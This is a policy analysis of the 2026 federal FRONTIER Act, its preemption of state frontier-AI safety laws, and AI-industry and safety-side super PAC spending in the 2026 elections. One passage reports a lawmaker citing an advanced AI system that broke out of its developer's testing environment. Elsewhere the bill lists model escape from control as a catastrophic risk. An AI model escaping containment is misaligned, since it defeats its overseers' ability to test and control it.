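On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, such as rules on how its maker must test it before release. States could still have regulated how people use a model, for example by forbidding hospitals to rely on a chatbot for diagnoses.

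In return, companies with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that they would have had to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in immediate danger. Private auditors, certified by a centre within the Commerce Department, would have examined the companies twice a year.

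These duties resembled those in state laws. The Institute for Law & AI compared the draft's rules on transparency and incident reports to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers at DLA Piper also thought the draft drew on state laws. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. Her office also named two California laws that the draft would override for other reasons. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of the other concerns watermarks on AI-generated content.

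Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, but most of the safety advocates, unions and consumer groups that commented did not. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. ARI had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts that week to pressure Trahan. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and to loss of control over AI systems but rejected preemption. The president of the AFL-CIO called any attempt to tie the states' hands "not acceptable", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Obernolte's former partner Ted Lieu, said the draft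 could not serve as a basis for "productive dialogue".

On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote that the industry would "weaponize" the preemption clause in court. They had grounds for concern, because development and use are hard to separate. If a state bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm, it is regulating use, but the developer may have to retrain the model to comply. A company could then argue that the state is regulating development.

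### What the FRONTIER Act would require

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors divided most of the draft into eleven smaller bills and put the safety rules in a separate one. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, split evenly between the parties, introduced the safety bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act.

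The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning toward that total. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that such a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

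Each tier of developers has its own duties as well as those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
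| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register with the department; publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor every year; report regularly on risks from using its own models internally |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safeguards at least every six months |

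Both upper tiers would need outside examiners. The annual auditor would check whether a company has followed its own plan, so a company that promises little could pass easily. The verification organization would decide whether the safeguards are good enough, based on whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and size.

That test could be lenient. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so an assessor who compared only the two figures would pass the model. Verification organizations would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim could prove willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

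A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per day for each violation. The maximum for a 30-day violation would be $30 million, the same as SB 1047's cap on a repeat violation involving a $100 million model. The federal government could sue, and so could state attorneys general who signed up to receive the reports.

The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by order, without going to court, a power the state attorney general did not have under SB 1047. The Secretary would have to find that developing, releasing or internally using the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect before that finding was complete and would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, but until the final order, courts could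 hear only constitutional challenges. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Neither the president nor any other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way.

Two provisions should reassure the industry. A start-up that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years does not have to write a safety plan or hire an auditor. The new under secretary at the Commerce Department who runs the scheme may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

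### What the states would lose

Section 9(b) would bar states and local governments from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" state statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" could be read as sparing laws already in force.

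States could still:

- enforce general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, if this puts no duties on developers about how they build, test or release models;
- protect minors, for example through age verification or parental controls;
- set rules for their own agencies' purchase and use of AI.

This is much narrower than the June draft. California's training-data law would probably survive, because its disclosures do not concern catastrophe. Even much of SB 1047 might survive under the wording of Section 9. A state could argue that requiring developers to be able to shut a model down, holding them liable for failing to take reasonable care, and protecting whistleblowers all fall outside the three areas. Companies would reply that such rules conflict with the federal scheme, and a court would have to decide. In both California and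 Colorado, the industry had resisted liability more than anything else, and Section 9 does not explicitly protect companies from it.

The new clause is broader partly because it has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's would have lapsed after three years. Keith reported that Fiefia criticised a three-year provision in the bill at a panel in December, but the text that the sponsors introduced contains none. The preemption would therefore last until Congress repealed it, however the technology changed.

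The clause also protects more companies than the federal duties cover. Section 9 counts anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model as a developer, with no computing threshold. A state might therefore be unable to require incident reports from the maker of a model trained with 10^25 operations, even though federal law would not require them either. The gap may be smaller for transparency and audits, because those parts refer to "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines only for frontier models. Section 9 could still prevent states from responding to part of the danger from smaller models that Newsom raised in his veto of SB 1047.

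### Trahan's floor

On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that changed Section 9(b) to floor preemption, so that stricter state laws would stand.

Utah's HB 286 allowed 15 days for incident reports, against 72 hours in the federal bill, so it would have been the weaker law had it passed. If another state required a report on every incident within 24 hours, the July text would override both states' deadlines, while the November outline would override only Utah's. A company could meet all three deadlines by sending one report within 24 hours, so a patchwork of deadlines would add little to its work.

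Comparing whole laws is harder. HB 286 put its heaviest duties on developers that earned at least $500 million a year. A company that earned $600 million a year but had spent only $900 million on AI over three years would have needed a public safety plan in Utah but not under the federal bill. Utah's law would have been weaker than the federal bill on deadlines but stricter on coverage. The outline does not settle whether a court should compare such laws clause by clause or as a whole, and Trahan had not released the bill's full text by the end of November.

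According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the revision would also expand federal incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

### Positions in December 2026

Schruers told the December panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies needed a harmonised national approach. His example was state online safety laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data websites could use for them. Neither version of the FRONTIER Act would override those laws, since both leave the protection of minors to the states. His association, CCIA, estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate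 relies on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no guide to the value of overriding a few laws on frontier models.

Safety advocates were much friendlier to the July bill than to the June draft. ARI summed up its view in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft's preemption, endorsed the bill, according to a statement archived by Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought it still had flaws. Trahan's office chose which endorsements to publish, so they are better evidence of how far support for the bill had broadened than of opinion among safety advocates as a whole. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued at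 the panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. He thought courts could then resolve any direct conflicts under ordinary preemption law, without a special clause.

State officials of both parties have mostly resisted preemption. Republican governors had objected in both 2025 campaigns, and after the midterms Democrats were due to hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011. Governors would lose little under a federal floor, which would displace only state rules weaker than the federal ones. Fiefia said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep control over subjects such as children's safety and fraud. But he plans to bring back his own frontier bill in 2027, so he does not seem willing to wait for Congress.

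The Democrats who will control both chambers from January have not agreed on a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has declined to rule out a select panel on AI, while some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own powers. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a package ready for a vote in December. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and Trahan will have to reintroduce it.

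Her majority will not be enough to make the bill law. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 most bills need, and Trump could veto it. Obernolte had not accepted the floor by the start of December. Republicans who want one national standard have little reason to support a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in force.

### Did advocates lose or gain?

The sponsors' summary is direct evidence that safety advocacy shaped this bill. Section 9, the preemption clause, was written to displace three state laws on catastrophic risk (SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law) and would override almost nothing else. The duties the bill offers in exchange resemble the ones in those laws.

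Safety advocates' influence was greatest on what Congress offered in exchange for preemption, because the state laws they had campaigned for gave the sponsors a model. Their advocacy explains less about why Congress pursued preemption, since the June draft would also have overridden rules on training data and watermarks, which have nothing to do with catastrophe. Other groups also helped create the need for an exchange. They contributed much to the defeat of the 2025 moratorium, which had shown that Congress would not remove state laws without offering something in return.

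AI incidents also helped the bill. In the announcement from Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, justified it by pointing to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Such incidents would have increased support for federal rules even if no state had passed its own.

In March 2025 OpenAI offered only voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state rules on frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would grant relief from some of the same rules but impose mandatory, enforceable duties. By that measure the bill is a gain for safety advocates. It would apply in every state, require outsiders to judge whether the largest companies' safeguards are adequate, and allow the government to stop a dangerous model. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large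 developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. If he is right, some companies have come to accept duties that they or their trade groups fought in 2024.

Advocates would lose the ability to seek stronger rules from the states. Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary would choose the official who writes the rules and licenses the verification organizations. An administration that wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard could license lenient organizations and never issue an emergency order. State attorneys general could sue over missed reports and audits, but state legislatures could not write stricter requirements. Advocates would also lose their main source of bargaining power, since the threat of more state laws is a large part of why companies wanted a federal one.

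Even so, the July bill would probably leave advocates better off than the state laws alone, mainly because of the assessments and the emergency power. This counts against the idea that provoking the industry was self-defeating, at least in Congress. The November outline would be better still for advocates but is less likely to become law. If Congress passes neither, companies will still have to comply with the state laws, so delay is worse for them than for safety advocates.

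## The super PACs and the elections of 2026

While Congress debated preemption, some supporters of the moratorium were trying to influence who was elected to it. Leading the Future launched publicly on 26 August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium.

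### Leading the Future's committees and donors

The main super PAC passes much of the money it raises to two others, American Mission, which spends it on Republican races, and Think Big, which spends it on Democratic ones. Each received $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, and another $3 million went to American Mission Florida, a committee for state elections, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. American Mission and Think Big each received another $10 million in the second quarter. This arrangement lets the same donors praise a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" while attacking a Manhattan Democrat over his links to Trump's immigration crackdown.

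Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the network. Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, the Republican consulting firm, and was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and he is also a spokesman for Fairshake.

Four people gave nearly all the money that the network's main committee reported for 2025. The committee raised $50.3 million that year, including $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, Gizmodo reports. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz also gave $12.5 million each. Everyone else gave about $300,000 in total, although the launch announcement called the network "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators" (quoted in Piper 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*). The launch publicity also named the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.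 In the first quarter of 2026 the committee raised another $25 million, all of it from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm.

The network's own totals are much larger. It claimed more than $100 million at its launch, $125 million by the end of 2025, and more than $140 million in April 2026, when the main committee had reported about $75 million. Unpaid pledges probably explain part of the gap. The Brockmans had pledged a second $25 million for 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. That pledge, the $25 million that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders paid early in 2026, and the $50.3 million from 2025 add up to about $100 million. The other $40 million or so may have gone to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, or to other affiliates, or may also have been pledges. The network therefore had less to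 spend than politicians were hearing, and its influence depended partly on what they believed it could spend.

### OpenAI and Greg Brockman

OpenAI has not given money to Leading the Future, although headlines often call it the company's super PAC. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, stated that the company had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It added that Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that the company did not direct the network or "have visibility into their operations".

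The separation is less complete in practice. Brockman told WIRED that his political giving served OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures". Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, advised Brockman on his political spending and held talks with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, before the network launched. None of this contradicts OpenAI's statement that it does not direct the network, but the president and the chief lobbyist of one of the companies most affected by catastrophic-risk bills were both involved in the network's early days.

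Brockman's other donations also bear on his motives. His largest political gift before 2025 was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton. In September 2025 he and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, as much as they gave to Leading the Future that year. Trump opposed state AI laws, so both gifts could have served the same purpose, but the one to MAGA Inc. also won goodwill on chips, data centres and other matters where OpenAI needs the president's support.

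Seven of Brockman's employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers launched in June 2026 partly to counter Leading the Future, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he would not pay the second $25 million because the network had become "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. NDTV Profit attributes the decision to employees' anger after the campaign against Alex Bores. Two weeks later Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

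### Meta's state committees

Meta funded its super PACs with company money. In August 2025 it launched Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, led by Meta executives Brian Rice and Greg Maurer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*, this super PAC was created to support candidates of either party who oppose AI regulation. In late September Meta announced a second committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. The Los Angeles Times reported planned budgets of $20 million for the California committee and $45 million for the second. Meta therefore planned to spend more on state elections than Leading the Future is known to have spent on federal ones.

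The second committee aims, among other things, to counter state efforts to regulate AI, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Those efforts included catastrophic-risk bills, and Meta had opposed one of them, SB 1047. But Meta also had a more immediate problem in August 2025, when Reuters reported that internal rules permitted the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. Laws to protect children from chatbots would affect Meta's products directly, and supporters of such laws include parents and conservatives who have no connection with the safety movement. Meta's committees are therefore better evidence that the industry would have organised anyway than that safety advocates provoked it.

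### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores is a former computer engineer who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly. In 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan House seat Jerry Nadler was vacating. Leading the Future announced in November that it would try to stop him and presented this as retaliation for his bill, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. It also promised to oppose politicians nationwide who "play political games with the future of American leadership" on AI.

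The network's first candidate advertisements appeared in December. One supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican who had done legal work for Elon Musk's super PAC, and the other attacked Bores. By February the attacks were mostly about immigration. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company that has contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and mailings urged voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. He also pointed out that the network's donors included Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and supported Trump's border policy.

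Leading the Future supported the version of Bores's bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed, after she had persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. The network continued to oppose Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. The campaign makes more sense as a warning to other legislators, since one new House member could do little on his own, though the network's leaders may sincerely have feared what he would propose in Congress.

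Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Micah Lasher, another state legislator, had 39.1 percent, Bores had 35 percent, and Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, had 11 percent. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act but "didn't attract the same industry targeting", WYSU (2026) reported. Nadler, Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported him, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million on his behalf, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. On election night Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you".

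Lasher may be worse for the industry than Bores would have been, because he wants a moratorium on building data centres and Bores did not. Dean Ball, the analyst who had opposed SB 1047 and was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it would not be "crazy" to argue that the network should have backed Bores. The $8 million therefore bought little influence over how this district's representative would vote on AI, though Bores's defeat may still warn state legislators about the risks of sponsoring such a bill.

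### How much each side spent on Bores

The published totals differ because they count different groups.

| Account | Against Bores | For Bores | Who counts as "for" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR NEWS, from federal filings | $8.2 million | $13.2 million | Public First's network |
| NDTV Profit | $8 million | $15 million | Public First's network |
| Politico | $8 million | more than $18 million | All super PACs for stricter AI rules, including about $12 million from Public First |
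| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | All super PACs for stricter AI rules |

Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, adds the two sides' totals to reach the figure in the headline. The Intercept's figure of $21.3 million for the same race covers only the two main networks. Most of the difference is money from other supporters of Bores, such as the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, who pledged about $3.5 million. The $15 million for Public First may include work by its nonprofit that does not count as campaign spending in federal filings. Bores's claim that his opponents spent "over $10 million" is too high and probably comes from the amount they had reportedly pledged.

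According to the filings, which are the firmest basis for comparison, Public First spent about 1.6 times as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. All the groups on his side together spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. Counting Bloomberg's $10 million, outside groups spent at least $37 million on the race, and little more than a fifth of that went to attacks on Bores.

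### Did the attacks help him?

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which shares Bores's aims, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future became involved. Piper, writing the day before the primary, also argued that Bores had gained support under attack. She thought the crypto industry's method had worked because few voters paid attention to crypto, while many people had begun to care about AI. Bores called the AI industry's openness about its motives "nothing but a benefit".

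The attacks were only one possible cause of the rise from single digits to 35 percent. Candidates for an open seat often start with low support because few voters know them, and this one had $13 million or more of advertising in his favor. A better test would compare two polls taken in the ten weeks between the network's first advertisement, in early December, and Public First's first spending on the race, which Bloomberg Government reported on 19 February. Leading the Future spent about $1.1 million in that period, largely unopposed on the air. Calvin's comparison covers the whole campaign, so it cannot separate sympathy over the attacks from the effect of money spent to defend him.

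There is better evidence that the attacks prompted donations. Newsday (2026) reported Larsen's statement that his decision to help Bores "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates, though Leading the Future made the threats, not OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Public First raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which included the primary, and its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against this kind of spending. They were fundraising at the time and had a reason to describe the donations that way, but the timing is consistent with their explanation.

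So the attacks probably left Bores stronger than he would have been if nobody had spent money on the race, mainly by bringing him publicity and rich allies. He might still have been just as strong, or stronger, with those allies and no attacks. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, dismissed the talk of a strategic victory: "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." But Leading the Future's election-night statement didn't mention Bores, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign of this kind.

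### Public First and Anthropic's money

Public First has almost the same structure as its rival, Leading the Future. The nonprofit Public First Action raises most of the money, and three super PACs work with it: Defending Our Values for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the network in late 2025, about three months after Leading the Future launched.

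The committee appears to have been a response to Leading the Future. Newsday describes it as created explicitly for that purpose, and Carson told the Los Angeles Times that Leading the Future's attempt to "replay the crypto battle" meant his side had to engage. He had an interest in looking like the defender, but the dates support him, and there is no sign of an earlier plan for a super PAC of this size. There were, however, already organisations and donors that could move quickly. Newsday calls the committee an outgrowth of a nonprofit that Carson had helped fund to push for AI regulation, and he said that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything.

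Public First's founding is a clearer case of counter-mobilization than anything the industry did. Leading the Future's founders had several reasons to enter elections in 2025, while Public First's founders named one, acted within months, and raised more money when their opponents attacked a candidate. Their opponents' actions were much of the reason safety advocates had a large electoral network in 2026.

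Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation of $20 million on 12 February, complaining that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political organisations. It said it wanted to support public education about AI, transparency rules for the most powerful models and limits on preemption. Bloomberg Government reported the gift under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*. When Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, it said neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate, a restriction missing from its February announcement.

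The restriction applies only to Anthropic's own money, which can still free other donors' money for elections. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million from other donors and wants to spend $20 million on public education and $30 million on elections. Without Anthropic, it might spend $10 million on education and $20 million on elections. If Anthropic gives it $20 million for education alone, it can spend all of the other $30 million on elections. Election spending has then risen by $10 million, although none of Anthropic's money has gone to a candidate. A larger education budget also lets the nonprofit spend more on elections under the tax rule that limits such spending.

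People at Anthropic also gave directly. Dario Amodei donated $1 million to Public First PAC in the second quarter of 2026, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. Before that, Anthropic employees had given Bores's campaign $168,500, and one of them was the only donor in 2025 to Dream NYC, a small super PAC that supported him. In April the company set up AnthroPAC, an ordinary PAC to which employees may each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

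Most of Public First's other donors are unknown. It claimed to have raised $80 million by the end of June, and Anthropic had given $20 million of that, or a quarter. Scripps News later reported that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, apparently by comparing the June total with donations that now included July's. If nobody else gave in July, Anthropic's share was 40 percent, or $40 million of $100 million. Jobs and Democracy, which paid for most of the network's support for Bores, received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in the second quarter and $3.3 million from Public First PAC. About three-quarters of the money it received from within the network that quarter came from donors whom the public cannot identify. By contrast, the public knows who gave most of Leading the Future's reported money. Vlasto complained of "dark-money groups" that Anthropic funds. The complaint was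 fair about the nonprofit, although his own network has one too.

Public First did not always support the industry's harshest critic. In North Carolina it spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, co-chair of the House Democratic commission on AI, against Nida Allam, a progressive challenger who had promised to take on the AI lobby. For that reason, The Nation (2026) treated both networks as billionaires' vehicles. Supporting Foushee fits a network that wants particular rules for powerful models and friends on the committees that might write them, and a company would spend its money in roughly the same way.

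Guardrails Alliance was more hostile, spending more than $1 million each against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican. Both candidates lost. Leading the Future had supported both, so by the autumn the safety side was using the method its opponents had taken from the crypto industry.

### The November results

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November, and candidates from both AI networks were among the winners.

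| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Direct spending on federal candidates by 26 October | About $35 million | About $24 million |
| Share of that direct spending on the Bores race | 24 percent | 54 percent |
| Candidates backed who won | 41 of 48 (85 percent) | 10 of 17 (59 percent) |

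The second row combines the Intercept's analysis of federal filings, as HR NEWS reports it, with the $27.38 million that UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives for Leading the Future's primary spending. The row leaves out issue advertisements, state elections, money given to other groups and the last week of the campaign, which probably account for much of the gap between the rows. For instance, Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported Scott Wiener, and Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship. But Public First has the larger gap, nearly $39 million, and its total is its own claim.

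Leading the Future's 85 percent win rate matches Fairshake's rate in its larger races in 2024, and both are misleading because they depend on which races the groups chose. If 40 of the 48 candidates were in safe seats, with a 97 percent chance of winning each, and the other eight had a 30 percent chance, an average of 41, or 85 percent, would win even if the network's money had no effect. A group could improve its record by backing more incumbents. Public First's lower rate may mean that it took more risks, as it did with several Republicans who lost in a Democratic year, and not that its money was less effective.

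Primaries are a better place to look for an effect, because most voters in a safe seat have already chosen a party and the nomination decides who represents them. Leading the Future concentrated its spending on primaries. In one round it promised $1.5 million to three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa who faced primary challengers in reliably Republican districts, Fox News reported. Trump had already endorsed two of the three, so a primary win by either is weak evidence that the money mattered. One of the two, Flint, won the nomination but lost the general election.

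Both networks had largely withdrawn by the autumn, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. The main exception was South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham lost with 46.5 percent of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Figures for the support she received range from just over $2 million, counting only American Mission, to $4.8 million, which also includes a new super PAC, Building the Future. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Building the Future as closely linked to the network.

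Public First's best results were the victories of Wiener and Rutinel, who had both sponsored state AI laws. The winners backed by Leading the Future are less certain allies. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after the network spent $2 million on him, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

Voters had turned against the industry by then. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. WIRED reported that 56 percent of exit-poll respondents called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision (cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*). Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. In June, however, David Shor's Blue Rose Research had found that AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues. Some of the difference may reflect a real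 change in opinion during five months of AI-enabled hacking and local fights over power supplies. The way the question was asked probably also contributed, since people often say yes when asked directly whether a subject matters to them.

The exit polls do not show that voters wanted catastrophic-risk bills in particular. People would complain about data centres' use of electricity and land even if nobody had warned about extinction. AI alone also cannot explain the national result. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

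### Why the donors entered elections

The launch date fits several explanations. It came after the moratorium's defeat and Fairshake's success, while California was considering SB 53. It was also the natural time to start for any group that wanted to influence the 2026 primaries, which began in March. The date is therefore evidence against a slow build-up unrelated to events, but it cannot show which event mattered.

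The network's choice of first states is more informative. It announced that it would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The first three were among the few states with catastrophic-risk bills pending or awaiting a governor's signature. They also had big congressional delegations and many other AI bills, so a network worried about state regulation in general might have chosen them too. Ohio had no well-known catastrophic-risk bill, but it did have data centres.

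At the launch, Vlasto and Moffatt described "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and create a patchwork of regulation, and they promised to be the counterforce. According to Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, the Washington Post reported that the aim was "to quash a philosophical debate" within the industry about AI overpowering humanity. This is the most specific contemporary evidence that the safety movement provoked the campaign, because it refers to the movement's central idea. However, the description is the newspaper's, and the founders' stated objection to a patchwork covers far more laws than the movement wrote.

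Kovacevich made the causal claim most directly, telling Fortune that without Anthropic's efforts to advance state AI laws, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily". His "necessarily" leaves room for doubt, and he runs a trade group that opposes many such laws. By August 2025, Anthropic had done little to provoke a network of this size beyond its measured support for SB 1047 and Amodei's article against the moratorium. Safety groups had done much more, so the claim is more plausible if it refers to the safety movement as a whole.

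The network spent 15 percent of its total on the Bores race, a small share if its main purpose was to punish legislators who wrote catastrophic-risk bills. It also does not appear to have spent anything against Wiener, an obvious second target. The network may have learned from a Bores campaign that had gone badly. Or punishment may always have been a small part of the plan, with most of the money meant to win the goodwill of people likely to be in Congress anyway. Bloomberg's reporters noted that access to lawmakers helps a group block or dilute legislation, which is easier than passing it. An industry would want such access whatever the states were doing.

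The crypto industry supplied much of the rest, including the methods. Both of the network's leaders had senior roles in the crypto super PAC Fairshake, according to the Center for AI Safety, and Lehane had helped launch it. People who have run a successful super PAC also have a professional reason to propose one to another wealthy industry.

Catastrophic-risk bills explain why the network targeted Bores, and probably why it chose three of its first four states, but they are a much weaker explanation for why it exists. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes during the election cycle, mostly to Republicans, and Leading the Future received less than half of it. The two had already promised to support friends of technology and oppose its critics. Even without such bills, they would probably have given to an AI super PAC in 2025 or soon afterwards, but its first target would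 have been somebody else.

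## What happened to the state laws

No state had a catastrophic-risk law when Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Within a year, California had enacted SB 53, New York the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois SB 315. The industry's campaigns failed to prevent these laws, but all three leave out the clauses that companies had fought hardest in SB 1047. Only SB 53 was in force by December 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law gives developers until 2028 to publish safety plans and hire auditors.

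### The clauses compared

New York's law changed the most. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) closely resembled SB 1047 when it began in March 2025, with an annual audit, protection for whistleblowers and penalties tied to the cost of computing power. The version that passed in June had none of the three. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers replace it, and in March 2026 she signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

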